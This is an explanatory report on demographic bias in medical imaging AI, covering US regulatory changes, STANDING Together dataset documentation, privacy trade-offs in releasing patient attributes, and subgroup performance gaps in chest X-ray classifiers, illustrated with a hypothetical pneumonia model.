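The FDA missed its June 2025 deadline for the final guidance. The law still stands, but no company has to submit a plan until the FDA finishes the guidance.

The administration regards diversity programmes as wasteful and discriminatory. Supporters of the plans answer that a trial should show whether a treatment works in the people who will take it, and that companies have often enrolled people who differ from those patients. The two sides disagree partly about whether an enrolment goal is a racial preference or a description of the target population. A goal is better seen as a description when companies base it on data about who has the disease, as the draft guidance recommended.

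The plans would have done little for the pneumonia project anyway, because they concern people a company recruits, not patients whose existing X-rays are reused.

### Bias and fairness in federal AI frameworks

In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI. His replacement order called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Many organisations use this voluntary framework, published in January 2023, to structure their checks on AI. It lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

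Eto and colleagues go further, stating that NIST has already removed bias and fairness considerations from the framework. This needs checking against the current text, because their history of the framework is unreliable. They describe it as incorporating President Biden's order, which was issued nine months later. The Action Plan's list does not explicitly mention bias or fairness, so NIST could follow it and still keep advice on measuring errors across patient groups.

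Some IRBs cite a federal framework as evidence that a study treats groups of people fairly. Eto and colleagues rightly warn that these IRBs' standard will change if a new administration rewrites the framework. They prefer to rely on the Belmont Report and on device guidance, although the FDA has withdrawn one of the device texts.

### The end of compulsory model cards

The change most relevant to hospitals concerns electronic health record software, which the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes. Since January 2025, a company that supplied a predictive tool with certified software has had to disclose 31 facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them,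 including who paid for the tool, the patients it was meant for, the data it was trained on, and how well it performed. People call such a disclosure a model card and compare it to a nutrition label.

In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop the model card requirement along with 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule, published in October 2026, removes only 14 criteria but still drops the model card requirement. It takes effect on December 28, 2026. Software companies will also no longer have to carry out and document risk management for these tools.

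ONC gave four reasons, which the California Department of Justice (2026) set out and disputed in a letter opposing the proposal:

- Clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards, and ONC knew of no public evidence that even one had done so.
- The expected savings and benefits had not appeared.
- Other technology companies working in healthcare did not have to meet the requirement, so oversight was inconsistent.
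- Dropping it would reduce the burden on developers and encourage innovation.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC added in the final rule that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal nondiscrimination rule.

The first reason is probably right about doctors and nurses on a ward. But the requirement was less than a year old when ONC proposed to end it, so there had been little time to study its effects. Most public comments on the cards opposed dropping them, and some commenters argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. California's inquiry into hospitals, begun in 2022, supports that argument. Many hospitals reported relying on vendors' assurances that the vendors' tools were unbiased, and generally could not see how the tools had been built. Some had removed race from the data without checking whether this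 reduced bias.

California also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated transparency about AI as important. This is weaker evidence, since the coalition surveyed its own members, who had joined because they cared about the subject. People who rate transparency as important also may not read model cards.

The financial case is hard to judge. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports savings of $108.1 million a year from 2027, continuing forever and discounted at 7% a year, which comes to roughly $1.5 billion (108.1 / 0.07 ≈ 1,540). That total covers every change in the rule, so it does not show what the model cards cost. Pennic notes that companies had to build and maintain screens showing the information to clinicians. ONC could have dropped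 the screens and still required companies to send buyers the same facts in a document.

ONC's reliance on other rules is the weakest part of its case. The FDA does not review many of the predictive tools in hospital records, because they are not devices or because the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements. The nondiscrimination rule binds hospitals, which need information from software makers to comply, and it leaves out administrative tools. California describes an algorithm at the University of California San Francisco that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that staff could double-book their slots. Staff double-booked poorer and marginalised patients more often. HHS does not count scheduling software as patient care decision support, so a hospital buying it may soon have no federal rule that helps it find out whose records the developer used.

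*The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that critics warned the model cards were the only federal transparency requirement for clinical AI inside certified records, which more than 96% of US hospitals use. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. A large hospital chain can probably insist on that, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power, and its patients are often the least like those in the training data.

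### From academic project to product

The table follows the pneumonia classifier from the university to the market.

| Stage | Requirement | Force | If ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing at the university | STANDING Together | Voluntary | No penalty |
| Submitting a paper | TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI or CLAIM | Journal's rule | The editor may return or reject the paper |
| Applying to the FDA | Enough test cases from important groups (21 CFR 892.2090) | Law | No clearance by that route |
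| Applying to the FDA | Good machine learning practice and the 2025 draft guidance | Guidance | Questions, delay and possibly new tests |
| Use in US hospitals | No discrimination through decision support tools (45 CFR 92.210) | Law, binding the hospital | Investigation and possible loss of federal funds |
| Sale in the EU from August 2028 | Article 10 of the AI Act | Law, binding the provider | No lawful sale, and fines |

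According to ONC's *Decision Support Interventions*, the model-card requirement covered another company's tool only if the maker of the certified record software offered it as part of its product. The requirement therefore never covered a classifier sold directly to radiology departments.

The first row doesn't require the team to check whom its images represent. The later rows give it reasons to check anyway, and all of them depend on the intended use. Before training the model, the team should write down what the classifier does, for which patients, in what setting and within what limits, as Eto and colleagues recommend. "Helps emergency doctors find pneumonia in adults at US community hospitals, and is not for children" would be enough to start with. The team can then compare its 30,000 research-hospital patients with that description while it can still add data from elsewhere.

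## Documenting who is in a dataset and who is missing

The pneumonia team intends its classifier for adults at US community hospitals. To compare those adults with the people in its training images, the team needs a description of the people in the images, and only the hospital that released the files can supply most of it. STANDING Together is the most comprehensive guide to what such a description should contain. Of its 29 recommendations, 18 cover documentation and are for curators, the people who build and release datasets. The other 11 cover testing and are for developers.

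### Origin and scope of STANDING Together

The programme began in December 2021 with funding to study bias by race and ethnicity. The organisers widened it because the characteristics linked to poor health, such as caste, differ between countries. They reviewed existing standards, surveyed experts and drafted 30 items.

They then ran a Delphi study, in which a panel votes on proposals over several rounds and the organisers revise the wording between rounds. The first round had 194 voters from 25 countries, the second had 106 voters, and the third, which covered a single late addition, had 71. Twenty-six people met in Birmingham, England, in June 2023 to settle the list. They considered 32 candidate items, one of them new, and dropped three.

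The online rounds removed no items, because removal required 75% of voters to want an item excluded and none reached that level. The 26 people at the meeting made all the cuts, keeping only items with at least 70% support. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that online voters may have accepted most items without much thought, and that forceful participants may have swayed the meeting. The process is therefore better evidence that the list omits little than that every item on it is necessary.

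The meeting also agreed on a scope statement that describes the recommendations as "best practice". Curators who cannot meet an item should explain why and flag the gap as a possible source of harm. Alderman and colleagues want a written reflection on each item, not a yes or no, and they see being frank about a dataset's limits as a strength.

### The 18 documentation items

Six items (1.1a to 1.1f) cover what the dataset is and where it came from. Curators should write a plain-language summary that includes the number of people and how to tell when several records belong to one person. They should give the dataset a permanent identifier and state its licence, purpose, funders and any uses to avoid. They should also explain where the data came from, what they told patients, how they chose the records, and what changed over the years, such as new scanners or treatments.

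Besides location, a dataset's origin affects how completely patients are described and which patients are included. Clinical trial staff may record ethnicity more completely than staff at a busy clinic because they have to complete a form, but the trial's entry criteria may exclude many of the patients that the clinic treats.

Items 1.2a to 1.2c cover the people in a dataset. Curators should summarise the groups included, explain how they chose the categories, and name any group they know to be missing. Some groups are left out deliberately, such as adults in a set of children's X-rays. Others are missing because of barriers, as when people with impaired mobility cannot travel to a trial's screening appointment. Curators should also explain whether patients described themselves or someone else described them, and give the proportions marked "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say". Item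 1.2c covers releasing the attributes themselves, which can conflict with privacy.

Another six items (1.3a to 1.3f) cover sources of bias:

- general limitations of the dataset
- changes to the original data, including any synthetic data
- missing values, and whether they are more common in some groups
- errors from devices or processing, such as pulse oximeters that overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin
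- exclusion caused by how or where the curators collected the data
- bias in the labels.

Labels need particular attention because a model learns to reproduce them. Alderman and colleagues cite an algorithm that used the past cost of patients' care as a label for how much care they needed. It underestimated how ill Black patients were because the health system had historically spent too little on them, and more data of the same kind would not have corrected the error.

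Changes to the data can also hide who is in it. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) treats one chest X-ray patient's recorded age of 238 as missing and puts five people with recorded ages of 118 to 124 in the oldest age band. It also treats every sex value other than male or female as missing, including the "O" in PadChest, a Spanish collection. These choices are defensible, but they affect who appears in the results, and readers can judge them only because the paper reports them.

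The last three items (1.4a to 1.4c) cover ethics and governance. Curators should list the approvals they obtained, the privacy laws they followed and any agreement that respects a community's authority over its own data. The Havasupai dispute shows why such an agreement can matter. Curators should also describe how patients took part in creating the dataset and include any formal assessment of its bias or social impact.

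### A partial record for the training images

If the curators have not written this documentation, the pneumonia team can fill in some of it. Suppose its training set has the same make-up as the NIH chest X-rays. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the subset of NIH images taken from back to front, the usual view for patients who can stand, is about 45% female and 56% aged 40 to 65. These figures mostly leave out patients X-rayed in bed, who tend to be sicker.

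| Item | What the team can write | What it cannot find out from the files |
|---|---|---|
| Data origin (1.1d) | One research hospital, whose patients were volunteers in clinical studies | What the hospital told patients about releasing their images |
| Sampling (1.1e) | About 60% of the hospital's frontal chest X-rays | Whether the other 40% differ |
| Groups present and missing (1.2a) | Both sexes, mostly middle-aged, with few or no people from ordinary emergency departments | Race, ethnicity, income and disability |
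| Recording of attributes (1.2b) | Age and sex accompany each image | Whether patients or staff recorded sex |
| Exclusion (1.3e) | People who did not qualify for a study or could not travel to one | How many people this affected |
| Labels (1.3f) | Software extracted disease names from radiologists' reports | Whether it made more errors for some groups |

The entry for groups is the most useful because it shows a mismatch between the dataset and the intended patients before training. The team should write "not recorded" for race and ethnicity so that a hospital considering the classifier does not assume somebody checked them.

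Other datasets have different gaps. In the same analysis, only 34% of the images from CheXpert, a large collection from Stanford, were of women. PadChest was 53% female, but most of its patients were over 65. Combining the three would give a broader range of ages but would not supply the missing information about the NIH patients.

### Attributes that can identify patients

Under item 1.2c, curators should release data on attributes linked to health, such as ethnicity, disability or income. Without this data, nobody can check whether a group is missing or whether a tool works worse for that group. But the same attributes make patients easier to identify. HIPAA's Safe Harbor rules allow a hospital to keep sex and race, so curators still have to decide whether to release them.

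People in small groups face the greatest risk of being re-identified. Of the roughly 125 people who share a sex and age in Safe Harbor's smallest areas, only two or three would belong to an ethnic group that makes up 2% of the population. Alderman and colleagues note that in some countries a person could face prison or execution if someone learned their sexual orientation from a dataset.

If a curator releases each person's attributes, an auditor can compare a tool's error rates across any groups, including narrow ones such as Asian women over 75. This is the best choice for testing, but patients bear the privacy risk, and the curator cannot recall an open file once people have downloaded it.

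Alderman and colleagues recommend publishing only group totals if individual data could identify or endanger someone. An auditor would then know, for example, that 2% of the patients belong to a group, but not which ones, and so could not measure a classifier's accuracy for them. A classifier that finds 90% of all pneumonias could be finding only half of those in a group with 2% of the cases, if it finds about 91% of everyone else's. The data holder could run the classifier on its own copy and publish results by group, but outsiders would depend on it having the staff time and willingness to do so.

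Curators can also merge categories. UK Data Service's *Considerations for common indirect identifiers* suggests aggregating, coding or removing health information that contains unusual combinations. For clinical trial data, the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada recommend a maximum re-identification risk of 0.09, equivalent to groups of at least 11 similar people, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *sharing anonymized and functionally effective safe data standard*.

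That minimum could be hard to meet in the pneumonia team's test set. If its 5,000 images came from 5,000 people, a group that made up 2% of them would have 100 members. Splitting that group by sex and eight age bands would leave about six people in each of 16 cells. Using four age bands would raise the average to about 12, but some cells would still fall below 11, and an auditor could no longer separate people in their sixties from people in their eighties. Losing that distinction would be serious because age matters in pneumonia.

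Merging ethnic categories causes a similar problem. An auditor who finds nothing wrong among "Asian" patients can't tell whether the tool works equally well for Korean and Bangladeshi patients. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) adds that a field allowing only one race or ethnicity misrepresents people who have more than one.

Controlled access keeps detailed attributes out of open files, but it can make it harder to document who is in a dataset. MIMIC-CXR images come without patients' age, sex or ethnicity, and researchers get these by linking the images to MIMIC-IV, which also requires credentialed access. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) did this for 60,547 patients and found age and sex for 94.6% of them, but race or ethnicity for only 79.0%.

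MIMIC-IV takes race and ethnicity from a patient's earliest hospital admission, so this information is missing for the 12,692 patients who had no admission record. Many of them were probably treated in the emergency department and sent home. A pneumonia classifier for emergency doctors would be used on many such patients, but an audit of it for ethnic differences would leave them out. Controlled access also keeps the data from anyone who does not qualify, which may include patient groups and journalists.

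Combining these approaches usually makes most sense. A curator could put sex and broad age bands in the open file, keep ethnicity and finer detail under controlled access, and publish totals for every group, including "unknown". Alderman and colleagues also want curators to document the privacy risk and their reasons for withholding data. An auditor can then tell whether a field was withheld or never collected.

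### What public datasets record

Most curators report much less than this. In *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025) examined 249 competitions held from 2018 to 2023, in which teams tried to build the best model on a shared dataset. Researchers often keep using these datasets for years. Thirty reviewers read the websites, papers and design documents for the competitions' 458 tasks.

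The sex distribution was available for only 30% of tasks, a detailed age distribution for 5%, and partial age information, such as a mean, for another 26%. For 41% of tasks, the organisers had not described the study population at all, and for 49% they had not explained how they selected cases. Where sex was available, the typical dataset was 52% male, but that figure may not hold for the other datasets.

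The data came mostly from rich countries. About 70% of tasks used data from the United States, 16% from China and 13% from Germany, while only 1.0% used data from Africa. A task could use data from several countries, so the percentages can add up to more than 100%. Relative to its share of the world's population, North America was overrepresented by a factor of about 16. The typical dataset came from a single centre, so the American data may represent few American hospitals.

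These figures cover competitions, not public datasets in general, and the reviewers could count only what the organisers had published. A hospital may have recorded its patients' ages without releasing them, but a developer who downloads the files also has only the published information.

Audits of other kinds of data have found similar gaps. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* describes a 2023 review of 110 magnetic resonance imaging datasets that found none from low- or middle-income countries. In the Gene Expression Omnibus, a public archive of data on gene activity, reporting varied greatly by disease. According to *The systematic assessment of completeness of public metadata accompanying omics studies*, sex was available for 75.9% of cardiovascular samples but only 10.8% of multiple sclerosis samples, and no multiple sclerosis sample had race, ethnicity or ancestry reported.

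Some open chest X-ray datasets have no demographic information. IU X-ray, for example, has 7,470 images from Indiana but no public breakdown by age, sex, race or ethnicity. Researchers could use it to measure a model's overall accuracy but not to check whether the model missed disease more often in women than in men.

Missing patient information makes it hard to know how unbalanced a dataset is. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) used models to estimate the missing values in a collection of 1.1 million public skin images, many of which lacked the patient's age, sex or skin type. Children made up 2.8% of the images with recorded ages and 3.0% of the full collection after estimation. Images of the two darkest skin types were rare before and after estimation. The researchers concluded that the imbalance came from how the images were collected, not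 from poor labelling.

That conclusion is plausible but weaker than the close match suggests. If the models were trained on the labelled images, which show mostly lighter skin, they may have classified too many of the unlabelled images as lighter skin. Dermatologists could test this by classifying a random sample of the unlabelled images.

Researchers sometimes leave out information that is available. *Evaluation of diversity characteristics in a large mental healthcare data platform* (Broadbent, Woods and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications that used mental health records from south London. Information on homelessness was available for 97.5% of patients, but only 5.8% of the publications reported it. Not every study needs that information, but homelessness is closely tied to mental illness, so leaving it out this often is hard to justify.

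### Errors in race and ethnicity fields

Race and ethnicity fields can be wrong even when they are complete. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (Freed, Bogan and colleagues, 2024) compared hospital records with how the parents of 4,333 children in three Michigan health systems described their child's race and ethnicity. The race entries matched exactly for 41% to 78% of children, depending on the system. After the researchers merged detailed categories into five or six broad ones, the match rose to 79% to 88%.

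When a record listed a child as Black, the parents agreed at least 97% of the time. But the records listed only 71% to 91% of the children whose parents said they were Black as Black, and 33% to 81% of Hispanic children as Hispanic. In one system, staff had recorded 33 of 51 Middle Eastern children as white, although the system had a Middle Eastern category.

*Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record* (Cowden, Drake and colleagues, 2025) found that the race and ethnicity in the records matched what families reported for about three-quarters of 561 patients in Kansas City. For patients with more than one racial or ethnic identity, the records were right only 35% of the time. Registration staff sometimes guessed to avoid asking an awkward question. The software also confused people, because its "Ethnicity" field covered only whether someone was Hispanic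 and its "Nationality" field was meant for ethnic background.

Both studies concern children, whose parents usually answer for them, but similar errors occur elsewhere. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* cites a small survey in which 33% of respondents at one New York clinic and 22% at another identified themselves differently from their records. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a comparison in which records listed 70.9% of Black patients as Black and 83.8% of Hispanic patients as Hispanic, but rarely listed anyone else as either.

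The effect of misrecorded race on an audit depends on which categories the patients are put in. In one Michigan system, 77 of 265 Black children were not recorded as Black, but 60 of those were under "other" or had no race on file, and only 16 were recorded as white. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of pneumonias in white children and 80% in Black children, and the errors in the records are unrelated to its performance. An auditor using those records would measure the 10-point gap as about 9.6 points but would undercount Black children by more than a quarter.

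Another Michigan system had a worse problem with ethnicity. It recorded 109 of 203 Hispanic children as non-Hispanic, and some non-Hispanic children as Hispanic. If children with no ethnicity listed on one side of the comparison are left out, the same 10-point gap would shrink to about 6.4 points. An auditor might then dismiss a real difference as too small to matter.

Making staff complete the ethnicity field does not necessarily improve the data. After the London mental health trust made the field compulsory in 2023, completion reached 100%, but Broadbent and colleagues found that staff were frequently choosing "not stated". Item 1.2b, which covers how curators obtained each attribute and how many entries are "unknown" or "other", is therefore as useful to an auditor as the percentages for named groups.

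Self-report is the best available standard, but answers can still vary with who gives them. Among 96 teenagers who could describe their own identity, Cowden and colleagues found that caregivers gave a different answer for 18, often by adding a more general or more precise term. Auditors should therefore be cautious about small differences between groups, even when patients supplied the data themselves.

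### Datasheets, living reviews and adoption

STANDING Together does not specify a documentation format. Alderman and colleagues point curators to existing ones, chiefly the datasheet, a set of 56 questions modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. Google researchers adapted it for medicine as the 83-question Healthsheet.

In *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared five such formats with STANDING Together. They divided its documentation items into 51 pieces of information and checked which ones each format covered. The Healthsheet covered the most, 29 of the 51 (57%). Thirteen were missing from all five formats, including the curators' competing interests and the biases that labelling may have introduced. A curator who completes a Healthsheet would still need to add a page or two to follow STANDING Together.

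Few curators have used any of the formats for medical data. One team screened papers and GitHub and found 260 completed documents, of which only 18 described health datasets. Eleven of these were datasheets and two were Healthsheets. Researchers cite the formats far more often than they use them. Of 1,332 analysable papers citing the datasheet, only 64 contained or mentioned one for an actual dataset. The searches could have missed documents that companies or universities keep private.

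Effort is a likely reason. Heinke and colleagues needed more than 15 people and over two months to prepare a Healthsheet for their own diabetes dataset, and they knew of no career or funding reward for doing it. In their survey of 29 people who make or use health datasets, users rated the formats useful in 37 of 45 evaluations. The survey was small and probably attracted people who already cared about documentation, so it is weak evidence of wider demand.

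Even well-known imaging datasets lack basic records of how people labelled them. *VIDS* (2026) scored four of them, including CheXpert, against its own proposed standard. They averaged 0.4 out of 5 for provenance, the record of who made each label, when and with what tool. The low average shows how little a new user can learn about individual labels, but it is not a fair measure of the curators' care, because they released the datasets before the standard existed.

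Documentation can also go out of date. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CheXpert, whose makers first published it without a datasheet. Some of them later helped write one, but the dataset's page does not link to it. The paper proposes a living review, a continually updated publication and database that connects each dataset to later findings about it, such as labelling errors or demographic biases. The demonstration covers 16 datasets of skin lesions and chest X-rays. Nobody yet checks the quality of contributions, and the review will depend on volunteers to stay current.

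There is little evidence on whether STANDING Together has changed what curators do. The competitions that Reinke and colleagues studied end in 2023, and Heinke and colleagues finished their search in September 2024, both before STANDING Together was published. Research on eye diseases gives some reason to doubt voluntary efforts. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found that US studies reported race and ethnicity more often in 2021, when the pandemic had drawn attention to health inequalities, but that the improvement did not last.

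The pneumonia team can publish its partial record with the classifier without waiting for the curators. It can also send a copy to the hospital that released the images and ask whether the hospital has race and ethnicity data it could publish as totals. The hospital may decline, but totals for about 30,000 people would carry little privacy risk if it merged the smallest groups.

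## Testing whether the data fit the intended patients

The pneumonia team's training images show volunteers at one research hospital, but the team wants to sell its classifier to community hospitals. To find out whether the difference matters, it has to test the classifier on people like the intended patients and look at the results for each group. STANDING Together has 11 recommendations for developers, which a team can follow in roughly this order:

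| Step | Items |
|---|---|
| Find or write documentation for every dataset | 2.1a |
| Name the groups at risk before testing | 2.2a |
| Compare the datasets with the intended patients and purpose | 2.2b, 2.3b |
| Report any use of attributes such as race or sex | 2.2c |
| Measure performance in the named groups, then look for others | 2.2d, 2.2e |
| Report any attempt to change performance between groups | 2.2f |
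| Report the data's limits and the results of earlier assessments | 2.3a, 2.3c |
| Plan for the risks that remain | 2.4a |

### Naming the groups at risk

Alderman and colleagues want developers to identify in advance the groups that a tool might harm or work less well for. Developers can find these groups by reading earlier studies, asking clinicians and patients, and running early tests. For the pneumonia classifier, the list might include people over 80, women, Black and Hispanic patients, people with another lung disease, and people too ill to stand. Hospital staff usually take front-to-back X-rays of patients who cannot stand, and these images look different from those of standing patients.

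Naming the patient groups before testing reduces the risk of chance findings. If a classifier works equally well for every group and the team runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will show a "significant" difference.

The team should also look for unexpected problems, then confirm them on new images. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example from the NIH chest X-rays. The researchers tested whether the internal features of MedGemma, a medical model that handles images and text, could reveal a collapsed lung. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random image with the disease scores higher than a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

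The AUC was 0.82 for all the images, but 0.63 when the researchers excluded collapsed lungs with a visible chest drain. A drain treats a collapsed lung, so the patients who most need a diagnosis are those without a drain. Only 92 images showed a collapsed lung with no visible drain, so the lower figure is uncertain. A team that compared only ages, sexes and races would have missed the problem.

### Comparing the dataset with the intended population

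*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the make-up of two datasets that resemble the team's training and test data, as percentages of images, not of people.

| | NIH chest X-rays | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 112,120 | 371,858 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 65,079 |
| Female | 43.5% | 47.8% |
| Under 20 | 6.1% | 2.2% |
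| 20 to 40 | 26.0% | 19.5% |
| 40 to 60 | 43.8% | 37.2% |
| 60 to 80 | 23.1% | 34.1% |
| Over 80 | 1.0% | 7.0% |

If the team's 100,000 training images have the same age mix as the NIH set, about 6,000 show people under 20 and only about 1,000 show people over 80, who are among the patients most likely to die of pneumonia. The team should remove the images of children, because its intended use excludes them.

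The table needs a column for the intended patients. The team could ask several community hospitals for the ages and sexes of adults who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department last year. The hospitals could supply totals without releasing any records. Census figures would be the wrong source, since older and sicker people have more X-rays than others.

A group can make up a small share of a dataset and still include enough people. Liu, McGrath and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Underrepresentation when Generalizing Causal Survival Estimates*, propose a more useful criterion for randomised trials. They call a group underrepresented if the trial cannot support a precise estimate for it. A rare group may need few participants if its members respond similarly to treatment, but more if their responses vary. The equivalent question for a test set is how precisely the team can measure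 the classifier's accuracy in each group.

### How many cases a small group needs

Suppose that 5% of the team's 5,000 test images come from one group and that 8% of those show pneumonia. That is 250 images and only 20 cases of pneumonia. If the classifier finds 17 of the 20, its sensitivity (the share of real cases it finds) is 85%. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error gives:

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 20) ≈ 0.16

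So the team knows the sensitivity only to within about 16 points either way. The formula works badly for so few cases and gives a range of 69% to 101%, though sensitivity can't exceed 100%. The Wilson method, which suits small samples better, gives 64% to 95%. The data therefore fit both a classifier that misses one case in twenty and one that misses more than a third.

To narrow the margin to 5 points, the team would need:

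1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 196 cases

At 8% prevalence, that means 2,450 images from the group. If the group is still only 5% of the test set, the whole set would need 49,000 images, nearly ten times what the team has.

Finding a difference between groups is also hard. If the classifier really finds 75% of pneumonias in the small group and 85% in everyone else, a standard significance test on the 5,000 images would miss this gap about four times out of five. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the classifier works equally well for both.

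Even large databases can have too few patients in some groups when researchers divide them finely. Adu Bonsu compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care, using a test set of about 50,000 admissions. Of 158 subgroups chosen in advance, nine showed a gap between the models that was clearly larger than a preset minimum. Only one of the nine, patients with a cardiac diagnosis, had enough people for a reliable result. Cardiac patients aged 80 or over scored highest on Adu Bonsu's index, which combines the gap with the death rate, but there were too few to draw a conclusion.

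These calculations assume that each image shows a different person. Several X-rays of one patient provide less information than X-rays of several patients, because the classifier tends to make the same mistake each time. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any difference between groups was due to chance. When each image was counted separately, 52% of the tests found a "significant" difference in false alarms, compared with the expected 5% when the tests accounted for which images belonged to the same patient.

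### Test sets that over-represent small groups

A team that wants to measure accuracy in a small group should collect extra images from that group. It could ask several hospitals for the group's pneumonia X-rays until it had 196, along with a sample of X-rays from members of the group without pneumonia. This would take far less work than labelling 49,000 images. The hospitals should supply all eligible cases or a random sample, because clear textbook examples alone would make the classifier look more accurate than it is.

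The team must then correct for the extra images when it calculates overall accuracy. Suppose again that sensitivity is 75% in the small group and 85% elsewhere, and that half the pneumonias in the test set come from the small group. The unweighted sensitivity would be 80%. If the group accounts for 5% of pneumonias in practice, the correct overall sensitivity is 84.5%. NHANES uses statistical weights for the same reason.

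Oversampling a group can also help in training, but it does not guarantee equal results, as some of the studies below show.

### Prevalence and false alarms

A test set with extra pneumonia cases cannot directly show how often the classifier's alarms will be right in practice, because that depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 patients if the classifier detects 85% of pneumonia cases (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of patients without pneumonia (its specificity).

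| Patients with pneumonia | Pneumonias found | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a test set with extra cases) | 425 | 50 | 89% |
| 8% (the team's test set) | 68 | 92 | 43% |
| 1% (X-rays taken for other reasons) | 8 or 9 | 99 | 8% |

A hospital that ran the classifier on every chest X-ray, including routine checks before surgery, might therefore find that more than nine in ten alarms were false. Doctors would soon learn to ignore them. The team should state the prevalence in its test set and ask each customer for the prevalence among its own patients. Even this table is optimistic, because sensitivity and specificity can also change when patients are less ill.

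Differences in disease prevalence can also look like bias. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that a chest X-ray model's area under the precision–recall curve differed by 1.6 points by sex, 4.1 by age and 8.7 by race. This measure partly reflects the share of alarms that are right, so it tends to be higher in groups where the disease is common. The race gap may reflect a real difference in accuracy, but this measure alone cannot distinguish that from a difference in how many people were ill.

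### Group differences in chest X-ray models

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained neural networks on three chest X-ray datasets (NIH, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert) and on a combined set of 707,626 images. They measured how often the networks labelled a patient with disease as having "no finding". In MIMIC-CXR, the networks missed disease more often in women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. They often missed it even more frequently in people who belonged to two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

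In the NIH set, the networks missed disease most often in men and in people over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest two explanations. The NIH test set had only 37 relevant images of people over 80, and its research patients may be less varied than patients at ordinary hospitals. They also warn that nobody had checked whether the labelling software made more errors for some groups.

The groups with more missed disease usually also had fewer false alarms. This would happen if the networks gave these groups lower scores overall. Developers choose a threshold to turn scores into a yes or no, and a group with lower scores reaches the same threshold less often.

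The tests in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* support this explanation. They cover 117 chest X-ray models for 13 findings, including pneumonia. Each model used a single threshold for all patients. Two hospitals recorded race, one in Boston and one at Stanford. No model showed a significant race gap at either hospital in AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. But false alarm rates differed by race, and the typical gap between the highest and lowest rates was 12 per 100 healthy X-rays in Boston and 6 at Stanford.

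Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model raised a false alarm on 13% of healthy X-rays of Hispanic patients and 28% of those of white patients. It found 50% of the disease in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients. Overall, race gaps in missed disease were not statistically significant at either hospital, probably because there were far fewer X-rays with each disease than without it.

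Despite these results, the models may have ranked patients more accurately in some groups than in others. In Boston, the test could typically detect only AUC gaps larger than about 0.08, and the typical gap was 0.06. More than half of the models did show significant AUC gaps between age groups within hospitals. Changing the threshold cannot close an AUC gap, so the pneumonia team should look particularly closely at older patients.

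The researchers also tried training on equal numbers of images from each racial category. This did not narrow the typical gap in false alarms, which was 9.6 per 100, compared with 8.9 without balancing. However, they balanced the data only while the networks learned to represent images. The final step, which linked those representations to diseases, still used the ordinary mix of patients, so a fully balanced model might behave differently.

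A developer could set a separate threshold for each group, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that small groups have too few cases to set one reliably. Race also has no clear boundaries, and making error rates equal can require making results worse for some patients. Alderman and colleagues ask developers to report any such methods they use, but neither recommend nor reject them. The pneumonia team could first try separate thresholds for X-rays taken standing up and in bed. An earlier researcher narrowed a racial gap in missed disease this way, and the method does not require recording patients' race.

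Newer models have similar problems. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero on public datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. CheXzero learned from X-rays and their written reports, without disease labels. On 666 CheXpert images, it matched or beat three radiologists overall for several findings, but its performance varied more between demographic groups than theirs did. This suggests that the model's gaps did not arise simply because some groups' images were harder to read.

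Some individual figures are less reliable. Yang and colleagues report a 100-point gap between young and old patients for breathing tubes in the neck, based on only 163 images in total. They also applied one threshold to all groups, so a difference in overall scores between groups could explain part of the gaps.

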